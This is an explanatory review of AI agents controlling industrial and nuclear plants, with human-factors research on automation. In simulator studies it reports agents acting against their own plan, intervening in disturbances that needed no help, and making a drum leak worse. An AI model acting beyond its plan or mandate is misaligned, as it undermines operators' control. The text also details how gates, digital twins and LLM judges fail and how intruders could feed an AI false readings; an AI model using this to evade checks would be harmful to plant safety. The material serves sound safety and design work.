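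Nylin and colleagues adapt the timing to the situation but fix the level of detail in advance, so that the human knows what to expect. In a plant, the machine might be compensating for a worn pump by opening the cooling valve, which is now at 80% and opens another 2% every hour. In seven and a half hours the valve will reach 95%, with little room to open further. It is better to tell the operator now that cooling will run short before morning, and offer to change over to pump B or cut the feed, than to sound an alarm at 95% and hand over control. The operator can then choose between plans, which is the level he works at, and check the valve trend if he wants.

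The design is still a concept. Automation this autonomous did not exist, so Nylin and colleagues modelled the design with a scripted scenario in a traffic simulator. We therefore don't know how well people would respond. The design also depends on the machine detecting when it is near its limits. A gradual loss of valve capacity is easy to forecast, but a sudden failure of the machine's computer gives no warning, and the basic control system has to keep the plant under control until somebody takes over.

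### Systems that act on real plants

At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, the oil company Aramco and the control-system maker Yokogawa have put several reinforcement-learning agents in control of a unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. The unit washes the gas with an amine solution and uses steam to clean the solution for reuse. Engineer Live's *AI agency* describes how engineers trained the agents in a detailed simulator and tested them on a wide range of disturbances. The engineers then introduced the agents one part of the unit at a time and left the existing safety and interlock functions intact.

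In preliminary results, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, with far fewer manual interventions. These are the companies' figures, and Engineer Live doesn't give the measurement period or the conditions of the comparison. It also says that the agents can adapt to situations outside their training, but reports no test of this. Operators still watch the unit and intervene when necessary. The savings come from running the unit efficiently under changing conditions, which is a different task from recovering after a pump breaks.

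Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written French news summary, reports that the same algorithm had earlier controlled two valves of a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days in January and February 2022. The plant then adopted it permanently. According to the March 2023 announcement of the adoption, it saved 40% of the steam that manual control had needed to hold a liquid level. On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa made the method a standard function of its control system. Le Fil IA reports that operators monitor it from their usual desk, like any ordinary control loop. The familiar display is convenient, but it could make it harder to remember that a learned controller is running, which can fail in ways that an ordinary loop doesn't.

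Researchers used a learned controller to adjust the power of PUR-1, Purdue's research reactor in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's July announcement, *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), describes how they linked the reactor to computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia. They first adjusted the power remotely with an automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement-learning model. The system moved one auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody at the site moved a rod by hand. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) calls the test a first for the United States.

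PUR-1 is a low-power research reactor, and making small corrections in steady operation is much easier than responding to an accident. Idaho National Laboratory stresses that the reactor's own safety controls could still override the system. People set up and supervised the experiment, but the announcement does not describe what the operators at Purdue did while the system ran. Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* describes a longer-term prospect in which staff in one distant control room monitor several small reactors at once. That would lower costs, but if two reactors had problems at the same time, each would get only part of the crew's attention.

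A more modest use of automation is in surveillance procedures, the regular tests of whether a nuclear plant's safety equipment is fit for use. Operators read values from their screens and copy them onto paper. If interrupted, they may record some control-rod positions at the start of a shift and the rest at the end. The 2024 paper on automating this work proposes that a computer-based procedure read all the values at once and compare them with their limits. It estimates that this could save up to three hours a shift and handle about 80% of the steps in the procedures that crews carry out every shift. Operators would enter the remaining values themselves. The paper leaves measuring the benefits to later tests.

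Copying numbers by hand may help operators notice slow changes. To preserve this benefit, the paper suggests requiring operators to review graphs and accept values before the procedure can finish. They could still do the test on paper to stay in practice, but a crew that is always busy might never do so. A schedule that requires an occasional manual test would be more reliable.

In the North Sea, the Norwegian oil company Aker BP is planning remote operation on a larger scale. Its Yggdrasil project has three platforms more than 150 km offshore and an onshore control room in Stavanger. Two platforms will normally have nobody on board, and the company hopes to leave the third unmanned for periods. Production should start in 2027. In POWER Magazine, Gerhard Koch, a vice president at the supplier Siemens Energy, describes one-button startup as an eventual goal. For now, the plan is for AI to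 recommend actions while people keep final authority.

Koch argues that software which gives a slightly different answer each time is a risk in a process plant, so AI has to work with control logic that always responds in the same way. A platform's startup sequence, with its steps in a fixed order, would be an example of such logic. Getting feedback from the equipment may be the harder problem. In the cooling example, a field operator walked to the pump and found that the shaft was still. On an unmanned platform, the same check needs a shaft-speed sensor, a camera or a robot. Unless someone has decided to provide one before the pump fails, a person may have to fly out by helicopter to check.

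### Containing a wrong command

Fast execution is useful only if the command is right. An operator who changes over pumps by hand has several minutes to notice a mistake, whereas a machine may finish in seconds. Hold points and limits on how fast the machine can move equipment allow more time to catch errors. Suppose a vessel's cooling valve is 50% open and must stay at least 30% open. If the machine can close it by no more than 2 percentage points a minute, a wrong command leaves 10 minutes before cooling becomes inadequate. The limit on opening can be much looser, so that it doesn't slow the response to a real loss of cooling.

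An irreversible step should have a forecast as well as an approval. The machine can run the step on a digital twin, a simulation kept in line with the plant by live readings, and show the result before acting on the plant. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) lists among its requirements a forecast that reaches far enough ahead to evaluate a recommendation before acting on it. But a twin that takes its readings from a faulty sensor will forecast from the wrong state, so for a step such as opening the blowdown valve, the operator should also check an instrument that the machine didn't use.

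An operator who has to approve 12 hold points in a sequence learns to press the button routinely. Two hold points that require information the machine lacks, such as a field operator's report that pump A is isolated, are better because the operator has to get that information before the sequence can continue. If a hold point only ever requires a button press, engineers can probably replace it with an automatic check.

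Operators sometimes take over too late partly because they get too little warning, and a plant can use a simulator to measure how much they need. Operators who have only been watching tend to need longer than those who have been working the controls, so the test should start with a long quiet period. If most crews take over within four minutes but the slowest needs nine, a five-minute warning is too short. The automation also needs a default action for when nobody responds, usually an orderly shutdown that it can complete without help.

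Connecting an AI system to the plant also gives intruders a possible way in. Many nuclear plants send data out through a one-way link, which lets a remote computer monitor the plant but not command it. Purdue's digital twin needs data to flow both ways, and Theos and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be able to tamper with its data and recommendations. They call for authentication, protection against altered data and security monitoring. A system that only gives advice can keep the one-way link, because the operator enters any commands.

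Where the AI sends commands, the closed list and permitted ranges limit what an intruder can do. He could still feed the AI false readings, like those from the sensor that read 1.2 bar too low, so that it issues permitted commands that push the plant towards a trip. The safety instrumented system therefore needs its own sensors, and neither these nor its settings should be reachable from the AI's network. The operator also needs a switch that disconnects the AI and leaves the basic control system running with targets he can see and change. Crews should practise using the switch, because a plant that has run with the AI for a year may behave differently without it.

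## An AI agent that performs all four stages

Several earlier examples came from a simulated plant that Vyas and Mercangöz built to test AI agents. When a disturbance occurs, these agents perform all four stages without human involvement, but they can only use commands from a fixed list, and the safety instrumented system can override them. Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so a mistake at one stage can cause errors in the next.

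### The plant and its faults

The plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor. The hydrogen leaves through the vent valve, and the liquid goes to a distillation column. Vapour from the top of the column condenses in a water-cooled condenser and collects in the reflux drum. Some of this liquid flows back into the column as reflux, which helps to separate the acetone, and the rest leaves as product. Five of the plant's liquid flows have a duty pump and a standby. Eleven interlocks protect the equipment, and six of them stop the whole plant.

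The 20 test scenarios use ten faults, including tripped pumps, a pressure sensor that reads low, a leaking drum and a condenser that loses most of its cooling. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two and three have three faults. The first fault starts 10 minutes into the run. Vyas and Mercangöz first ran each scenario without intervention to find out when the plant would stop. They then set the faults to last at least 10 minutes longer than that, so an agent has to keep the plant running past the point where it would otherwise have stopped. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

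### From a warning to a command

The agent's work passes through four programs:

1. The monitor uses T² and Q to detect that the plant is departing from normal.
2. A diagnosis program ranks the possible faults from a catalogue. One version uses fixed rules that match alarms, failed pumps and unusual readings to each fault's known symptoms. The other is a language model, which has to give evidence for and against each fault.
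3. A planning program looks up the three likeliest faults in a knowledge graph, a database of the plant's equipment and how it is connected. It then writes a short brief with the suspected fault, the goal and the commands that might help.
4. A language model turns the brief into a plan. Software rejects the plan if it names unknown equipment or breaks the limits on commands described earlier.

The lookup in the third step limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis. It covers three faults instead of one, so the right command can still appear in the brief if the diagnosis program ranks the true fault second. The lookup also starts from the active alarms, the failed pumps and any controllers that have reached the end of their range.

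### Five ways of checking an action

Because a permitted command can still do harm, Vyas and Mercangöz compared five ways of deciding whether to send a plan to the plant:

- *No further check.* The software sends the first plan that the plant's interface can accept.
- *A language-model judge.* A second call to the same model reviews whether the plan addresses the suspected fault, moves the plant in the right direction and stays clear of the trip limits.
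- *A digital twin.* Software copies the plant's current state and simulates the plan for 30 minutes. If no plan brings the plant back to normal, it sends the one with the best forecast, provided that this is better than doing nothing.
- *Rule-based gates.* The model submits a record with its plan, and fixed rules test the record.
- *Gates plus projection.* The plan has to pass the same gates and then a 30-minute simulation.

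After a rejection, the model receives the reasons and can try again, with at most four proposals per decision. If all four fail, the plant receives no new command unless the digital twin sends its best partial remedy.

The gates follow a framework that both researchers developed with the company Refiant, which Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, describe.

| Gate | What the plan needs in order to pass |
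|---|---|
| T0 | A complete and valid record |
| T1 | Evidence that appears in the plant's trusted data and supports this kind of command |
| T2 | A statement of the hazard that the command addresses |
| T3 | Authority for the command in the plant's current condition, with the required procedure steps done |
| T4 (projection only) | A simulated outcome that stays within the protective limits and is not much worse than doing nothing |

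A language model's diagnosis does not count as evidence at T1, so the agent can't justify an action just by asserting a cause. A plan that fails even one gate is rejected.

T4 measures the distance to a limit as a fraction of the distance in normal operation. If the reactor normally runs at 3 bar and the limit is 4 bar, the margin at pressure p is (4 − p)/(4 − 3). Suppose the pressure would peak at 3.4 bar if the agent did nothing and at 3.7 bar under its plan. If pressure is the reading closest to its limit, the plan reduces the smallest margin from 0.6 to 0.3. T4 allows a loss of at most 0.2, so the plan fails even though the pressure would stay below 4 bar.

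Misra and colleagues score the action separately from the diagnosis. If the agent doesn't know the cause, they count holding the plant steady, asking for a check or calling a person as valid answers.

### How well the agents detected and diagnosed faults

In four separate tests, the monitor confirmed a biased pressure sensor after 1.0 minute, a loss of condenser cooling after 1.5 minutes and a tripped reflux pump after 2.0 minutes. A vent valve that gradually lost capacity took 8.5 minutes. The delay for the pump is more serious than the longer delay for the vent, because a tripped pump stops the plant in about seven minutes, while a restricted vent takes nearly three hours. Detecting the pump trip therefore uses more than a quarter of the time available.

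For diagnosis, the fixed rules ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, did so in 15, and the larger GPT-5 mini in 18. All three methods ranked a true fault in their top three in every scenario. This scoring is lenient because half the scenarios have more than one fault, and identifying any one of them was enough.

In most of the mistakes, the agent confused faults with similar early symptoms, such as a restricted vent and a pressure sensor that reads low, which need different responses. If the sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, the agent can lower the pressure target to 2.5 bar, the lowest it may choose. The real pressure then settles at 3.7 bar, below the 4 bar at which an interlock acts. If the vent is restricted, a lower target may have no effect, and the agent would have to make the reactor produce less hydrogen, for example by lowering its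 temperature. A wrong diagnosis can therefore lead the agent to send an ineffective command, even if the command is within its permitted range and reaches the right controller.

### Plant stops with each model and check

Vyas and Mercangöz ran two campaigns. In the first, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes while the fault lasted, and a language model diagnosed the fault. In the second, the agent made one decision when the fault appeared and another only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure, and the fixed rules diagnosed the fault. The second campaign also included three open models, of which Llama 3.2 3B is the smallest. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop. The table shows how many did with an agent.

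| Model and campaign | No further check | Model judge | Digital twin | Gates | Gates plus projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions on events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, decisions on events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, decisions on events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, decisions on events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

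Every agent did better than no agent, but this is a weak test because the campaigns did not also compare the agents with simple automation. Eight of the 18 scenarios that stop the plant involve a tripped pump with a healthy standby and none of the hardest faults. An automatic changeover like the one in the earlier sections might have handled much of these eight without a language model.

The researchers also estimated the money saved, but they assumed that each stop cost a fixed $20,000. These fixed costs make up about 90% of the loss without an agent, so the estimated savings mostly reflect the reduction in stops.

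### An agent that made a leak worse

In one scenario, the reflux drum leaks. At normal rates, about 153 kilomoles of liquid condense into the drum each hour. Of these, 80 return to the column as reflux and 73 leave as product. The leak drains another 100. The level controller can cut the product flow, but even if it stops that flow completely, the drum still loses 27 kilomoles an hour.

In the first campaign, GPT-5 nano, acting without a further check, lowered the drum's level target. The controller therefore kept product flowing out of a drum that was already emptying. The plant stopped about 23 minutes into the run, compared with about 46 minutes without an agent. Since the leak began at 10 minutes, the agent cut the time between the leak and the stop from about 36 minutes to about 13.

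The command was within its permitted range and the controller carried it out correctly, but the agent had chosen the wrong response. It could have avoided this error without identifying the leak, because the falling level was reason enough not to draw out more liquid. With the digital twin, the agent cut the plant's feed and raised the temperature target at the top of the column. The controller uses reflux to keep that temperature down, so a higher target requires less reflux and leaves more liquid in the drum. The plant kept running until the leak ended.

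Giving the models more information did not consistently improve their results. Vyas and Mercangöz picked six scenarios that had gone badly and gave GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini extra material, including an operating manual and descriptions of how the process responds. In several runs, both models still called for more reflux while the drum was draining.

An error can also take hours to show its effect. When the vent lost capacity, GPT-5 nano, running without a further check, repeatedly cut the feed and changed the pressure target. This kept the plant running past 178 minutes, when it would have stopped with no agent, and the fault ended about 10 minutes later. But the changes had upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the reflux drum ran low. The plant stopped at about 237 minutes, nearly 50 minutes after the fault had ended.

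### When the right action is to call for help

In four scenarios, the condenser loses most of its cooling. Less vapour condenses, so the pressure in the column rises and the drum receives too little liquid. Vyas and Mercangöz simulated each permitted action separately, such as cutting the feed or starting a standby pump, from the plant's state at the moment of detection. No single action kept the plant within its limits, so the correct answer was to escalate to a person. Combinations of actions might still work, but the researchers did not test them in this analysis.

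During the campaigns, however, the agents had no command for escalating to the operator or shutting the plant down in an orderly way. An agent that recognised a hopeless case could only do nothing, and it was marked the same as an agent that had misunderstood the fault. In a real plant, the agent would need a command that calls the operator, and it would have to use it early, because these four scenarios stop the plant 9 to 13 minutes after the first fault.

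### Why no check was best throughout

The choice of check could not make much difference in many scenarios. Most of the agents failed the four condenser scenarios and the three with a leaking drum, whichever check was used. These seven scenarios probably explain why the number seven appears so often in the table. A capable model seems to have solved nearly all the others without help, so there was little for the checks to improve.

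The effect of a check also depends on what the model proposes. When a single pump tripped, Llama 3.2 3B running without a further check gave no command, so there was no bad action to block. With the gates, it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The record that the gates require and the feedback after a rejection may have led the model towards a usable command. If so, more of the benefit came from how the software asked for the plan than from the rules themselves.

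The digital twin and the gates miss different mistakes. A 30-minute simulation can't show that a drum will run low three hours later. The T0 to T3 gates can't predict physical effects, so a harmful plan with a complete record can pass. They also depend on the rules engineers wrote. In a separate test, a program submitted deliberately inadmissible proposals, such as bypassing a protective function, and the gates blocked them in 12 of 20 cases.

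Adding the projection never reduced the number of stops for GPT-5 nano or Llama, and in three comparisons it added one or two. This may be because T4 rejects any plan forecast to cross a protective limit, even if the plan would delay a stop that would happen anyway. The digital twin can send such a plan, and the delay may give someone time to repair the fault.

The language-model judge did worst. It had two more stops than no further check, both for GPT-5 nano in the first campaign and for Llama. It let through some plans that led to trips and rejected others that might have saved the plant. The judge is the same model looking at the same evidence, so it is likely to share the first call's misunderstandings. Rejecting plans is also risky, because doing nothing usually fails to save the plant. If 65 of 100 plans are good, and the judge rejects 10 good ones and 15 bad ones, then 10 of the 25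 retries must produce good plans just to match the result without a judge. A model that misread the plant the first time may not manage that.

Some of the differences may be chance, since Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once. In the second campaign, GPT-5 nano had two fewer stops with the gates than with no further check. If two scenarios changed, and each was equally likely to change for better or worse, both would change in the same direction half the time. Llama's drop from 13 stops to 7 is harder to attribute to chance, because six changes would all be in the same direction only about 3% of the time. But with this many comparisons in the table, one such result is not so surprising.

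### Idealised conditions

The simulation also made the agents' task easier than it would be in a real plant, because the digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, including its faults. A real plant's twin that didn't model the leak might have approved the lower target level.

The plant's clock also stopped while the agent made each decision. GPT-5 nano took an average of 8 seconds per decision with no further check and 118 seconds with the digital twin. Qwen3 8B, which ran on the researchers' own hardware, took 398 seconds with the gates and projection. A tripped reflux pump stops the plant in about 414 seconds, so a 398-second decision would leave about 16 seconds to detect the fault and start the standby pump. Faster hardware would help, but the stop counts for the slower combinations are weak evidence of how they would perform on a plant that keeps running.

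No human operators took part either, so the campaigns can't show how the agents compare with a trained crew or whether a crew would have caught the mistake with the drum.

### Similar errors in other agents

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports much better results on the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The plant tripped in 15 of 39 runs under basic control alone, but in none of the 39 runs with Claude Sonnet-5 set to reason at length before each decision. Across four versions of the agent, using three different models, 3 of 156 runs ended in a trip. This test relaxed two of the idealisations above, as there was a three-minute delay between a decision and its effect, and the agent's simulator was not given the true disturbance.

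The three trips began with different mistakes:

- Claude Sonnet-5, with less reasoning, mistook an imbalance in the raw materials for a sticking valve. It then chose the wrong protective function, and a vessel overfilled. With more reasoning, the same model diagnosed the same disturbance correctly and kept the plant running.
- GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have corrected itself, and its changes drained a vessel.
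- In another run, GLM-5.2 made the right diagnosis and began the right response, then switched to a wrong diagnosis. The corrections for a fault that didn't exist caused a vessel to overfill.

The automatic checks had passed every action that led to these trips. As with the vent in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, the harm built up over a series of steps that each looked acceptable. The agents also intervened in 42 of 60 runs where the plant needed no help, although only one of those interventions caused a trip.

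The main model still succeeded in all 39 runs when all the checks were removed. With the checks in place, only three of its proposals had been rejected. This fits the pattern in the table, where the weakest model gained the most from a check. But counting trips is a weak test of whether a check is needed, because a check that matters once in a thousand disturbances would probably have no effect in 39.

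Alhazmi's scenarios may also have been easier to solve. The agent could switch on two ready-made control functions that were known to keep the plant running. A fixed table of alarm responses that used the same functions kept the plant within its limits just as often as the language model did. The table identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 runs that needed a rescue, while the language model identified it at some point in all 15. The model was therefore clearly better at diagnosis, but avoiding a trip in these scenarios did not require a diagnosis. Alhazmi acknowledges that faults with no ready-made remedy would be a harder test.

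One failure in this study began before diagnosis. Someone had lowered the target for the product's composition, and the basic controllers couldn't reach it. The summary the agent received listed the target and the measured value, but not the gap between them. The agent took no action in any of three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. When the software added the gap as a separate line, the same model corrected the product to within 0.2 percentage points of the target. A plant that finds such a failure should therefore check what the agent was shown before replacing the model.

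Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, scored planning and execution separately, which makes it easier to see where an error began. Their agent ran a simulated unit that mixes liquids in four tanks, and they told it which fault was present, so it did no diagnosis of its own. They ran each fault ten times. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, two faults caused trouble in different ways:

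| Fault | Planning | Execution | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor | Right in 64.6% of attempts, otherwise an unnecessary detour through the bypass | Carried out every plan exactly, including the wrong ones | 6 of 10 |
| Worn pump | Chose a sound plan | Often switched on the worn pump as well, against the plan | 5 of 10 |

With the sensor fault, the execution stage carried out a wrong plan perfectly, so the planning error took effect. With the worn pump, the model in the execution stage revisited a decision the planning stage had settled. Vyas and colleagues suggest restricting the execution stage to the equipment that the plan permits. This would prevent the second kind of error, but it would also enforce a wrong plan. The newer GPT-4.1-mini made neither mistake and succeeded in all its runs. Two of these researchers also built the isopropanol plant, so the two studies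 are not fully independent.

Work on nuclear control rooms is more cautious about removing the human operator. *NuHF Claw* (2026) argues that giving an AI agent unconstrained authority to act would violate defence in depth, the principle of protecting a reactor with several independent layers. It proposes an agent that supports the operator as a co-pilot. Safety gates and a running estimate of the operator's mental state would limit what the agent can recommend.

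## How operators perform as automation takes more of the work

The AI agents in those simulations worked without an operator. In a real control room, an operator would have to take over when the agent stopped, and ideally notice when it was wrong. Psychologists began testing how well people do this with simpler automation, long before language models existed. They still disagree about whether people perform these tasks worse when the machine normally does more of the work.

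The main hypothesis is that a higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers operators' workload while the automation works, but reduces their situation awareness, so they cope worse when it fails. The loss should be greatest once the automation goes beyond diagnosis and starts to choose the response. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

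Even if the hypothesis is right, more automation may be worth having if it rarely fails. Suppose a planning aid saves 2 minutes in each disturbance it handles correctly, but when it fails, the operator needs 20 minutes longer than if he had been planning by himself all along. Ten successes then make up for one failure, so the aid saves time on average if it fails in fewer than about 9% of disturbances. But if those 20 minutes let the vessel trip, and a trip stops production for 12 hours, the aid has to fail less than once in about 360 disturbances.

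### Complacency, lost awareness and lost skill

Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* lists four problems of operators who are out of the loop. They may stop noticing changes after watching for a long time, trust the automation too much, lose track of the plant's state, or forget how to control the plant by hand.

Psychologists call excessive trust in automation complacency. It is most likely when the automation is very reliable, because the operator has seldom seen it make a mistake. Kaber and Endsley's example is an airliner that crashed on take-off from Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats for take-off, and the warning system they relied on to alert them to such a mistake failed.

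An operator can also lose track of the plant while watching it attentively, because automation can hide a fault. In another of Kaber and Endsley's examples, a Boeing 747 over the Pacific was gradually losing an engine, and the pilot did not notice until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In a plant, automatic level control can hide a leaking tank in the same way.

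Automating decisions may do more harm than automating monitoring, because people tend to remember what they have worked out themselves better than what they have only read. For example, an operator who decides to cut a vessel's feed to 40% has estimated how fast the vessel is heating and how long an electrician will need. If the automation then fails, he will still remember those estimates. If he only pressed a button to approve the same plan, he may have to look them up while the vessel heats.

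Operators can become complacent or lose awareness within a shift, but their skills fade over months or years. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can test for the first two problems but reveals little about skill loss.

### Endsley and Kaber's experiments

In the 1990s, some researchers hoped to avoid the trade-off by choosing a level in the middle of the scale. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris reported that people who had worked with intermediate automation kept better awareness and took over more successfully than those who had worked with full automation. Endsley and David Kaber then tested a ten-level scale. It differs from Sheridan and Verplank's in that each level divides four functions between person and computer: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it.

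Thirty university students played a game in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for letting them reach the centre. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation handed over full control three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the game froze three times for SAGAT, a standard measure of situation awareness, in which the student answered questions about the boxes on the screen, what they meant and what would happen next.

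Kaber and Endsley found no level that was best for everything:

- Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped to carry them out.
- They let the fewest boxes slip past at two higher levels, where the computer generated some or all of the options.
- They recovered worst from a handover at levels that let them queue boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley think these students were concentrating on future boxes and neglecting the current ones.
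- They understood the situation better when the computer made or shared the selection, perhaps because they had more time to look.

The last result is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. The third supports it only partly, because one of the levels with poor recovery was near the bottom of the scale. The data are also thin, because the 30 students did only two handover trials each. That makes 60 trials, or six per level if the levels were equally represented. The takeover task, a minute of eliminating boxes by hand, was much easier than finding out why a vessel has lost its cooling.

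### A meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published the best-known evidence for the trade-off in 2014. They found 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured success in different ways, such as the time to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few reported effect sizes. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, counting results as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. They calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

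For example, suppose people perform worst when working manually and equally well with either a diagnostic aid or a planning aid. Two of the three pairs of conditions then follow the ranking by automation and the third is a tie, which gives a tau of 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. The table shows the averages across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 |
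| Performance by hand after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages have the sign the trade-off predicts, but the benefit for routine performance is the most consistent. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two. Research on drivers' workload is also divided. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found a suboptimal workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

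The researchers then looked separately at six experiments that compared automation that handles information with automation that makes decisions. The average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They concluded that operators become much more vulnerable to breakdowns once a machine chooses the action for them.

The −0.90 seems to rest on only two of the six experiments. Going by the published values for each experiment, these were the only ones that measured performance after a breakdown, and their taus were −0.82 and −1. Onnasch and Manzey helped run both. The boundary may well be real, and the memory-based explanation is plausible, but two experiments from one group are not much evidence for a rule that designers are supposed to apply everywhere.

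Tau also measures how consistent an effect is, not how large. If all the differences are significant, tau is −1 whether each step of automation makes a takeover 5% longer or twice as long. Small experiments also often miss real differences, which this method records as ties.

The averages for situation awareness have a further problem, because the researchers counted some errors, such as unknowingly following wrong advice, as evidence of lost awareness. That inference is reasonable, but it makes it harder to use lost awareness to explain those errors.

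Fourteen of the 18 experiments tested students. The other four tested Air Force personnel who were new to the task, other military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Some experiments simulated process control, but none tested the operators of a real plant.

### Four studies in nuclear simulators

Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology doubted that the results would carry over to control rooms. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they reanalysed four older nuclear simulator studies, three from the Halden laboratory in Norway and one from the French utility EDF.

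The 2009 Halden study used the most automation. The automation took the simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did basic monitoring, while the operators helped when something failed. They had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant. To find moments when a crew was out of the loop, a process expert pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to lose track, and the researchers also used scores for awareness and task performance, video, simulator logs and interviews. They identified 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the crew was in the loop. After experts examined these 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. But the study did not vary the level of automation, so it cannot show whether these crews would have done better with less.

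In the 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from the simulator's records. One of their indexes counted the actions of controllers, protections and automatic programs, then subtracted the number of times an operator had replaced them by hand. Another used how long each was active. The indexes gave different rankings, and Jamieson and Skraaning could justify almost any classification by choosing among them. This is a problem for assigning one level to a whole plant, but less so for comparing two versions of the same procedure system.

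The other two studies, both from 2002, did compare versions of a procedure system. In the EDF experiment, participants worked more efficiently in routine conditions when the procedures were more automated. The degree of automation had no significant effect on their workload, situation awareness or performance in failures. The reported statistics are consistent with about six participants who each worked under three conditions, so the experiment was likely to detect only a large effect.

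The main test in Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) was the second experiment, at Halden. Eight crews of licensed operators carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. The crews worked manually and with three degrees of procedure automation. In the failure scenarios, a valve did not close when it should have.

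More automation did not significantly change the crews' response time, task performance or workload. Their situation awareness improved, although the difference between the four conditions only just reached significance (p = 0.05). But in their own ratings, operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation. The condition accounted for about 20% of the relevant variation in those ratings.

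Jamieson and Skraaning then compared the two procedure experiments with the meta-analysis's four experiments that had not used students. The table gives the tau values, with a dash where they list no result.

| Participants and task | Routine performance | Performance after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force personnel new to the task, routing drones | −0.82 | – | 0 |
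| Other military personnel, controlling several future drones | 0 | – | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in a full flight simulator | +1 | – | – |
| EDF procedure experiment | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Halden procedure experiment | 0 | – | +1 |

None of these six experiments found a loss of awareness or worse performance in failures, but only two have results for failures. The benefit in routine work appeared in only two of the six. These results are better grounds for doubting the general trade-off than for concluding that professionals handle failures well.

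### Kaber's defence and Wickens's objections

Kaber had himself criticised the evidence for levels of automation. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning report that he accepted that the experiments gave inconsistent results and that researchers should move away from artificial tasks. But he wanted to refine the levels, which he considered useful to designers, and was reluctant to abandon them before anyone had a replacement.

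Jamieson and Skraaning replied that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful. The field had spent about 65 years studying how to divide tasks between people and machines, and they suspected that the concept was faulty and that finer levels would not help. They also rejected the demand for a replacement, because evidence against a theory counts even if the critic has no better one. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, was closer to Kaber's position and argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's concerns.

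The Halden experiment sharpened the disagreement. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model, because a plant valve had failed while the procedure system helping the crew kept working.

In the cooling example, when pump A's coupling breaks and the procedure system correctly leads the operator through the changeover, the plant has failed but the automation has not. The trade-off predicts that the operator will do well in this case, perhaps better with more automation, but will have trouble if the procedure system goes blank halfway through or skips the step that opens pump B's discharge valve.

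Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have classified the same result as both routine performance and performance in a failure. In the table above, the Halden crews' task performance counts as routine. According to Wickens and colleagues, the 2020 paper treats it as performance in a failure and states that the experiment had no measure of routine performance. The plant had failed while the aid was doing its routine work. If the classification depends on whether one means the plant or the aid, the experiment can't settle the dispute.

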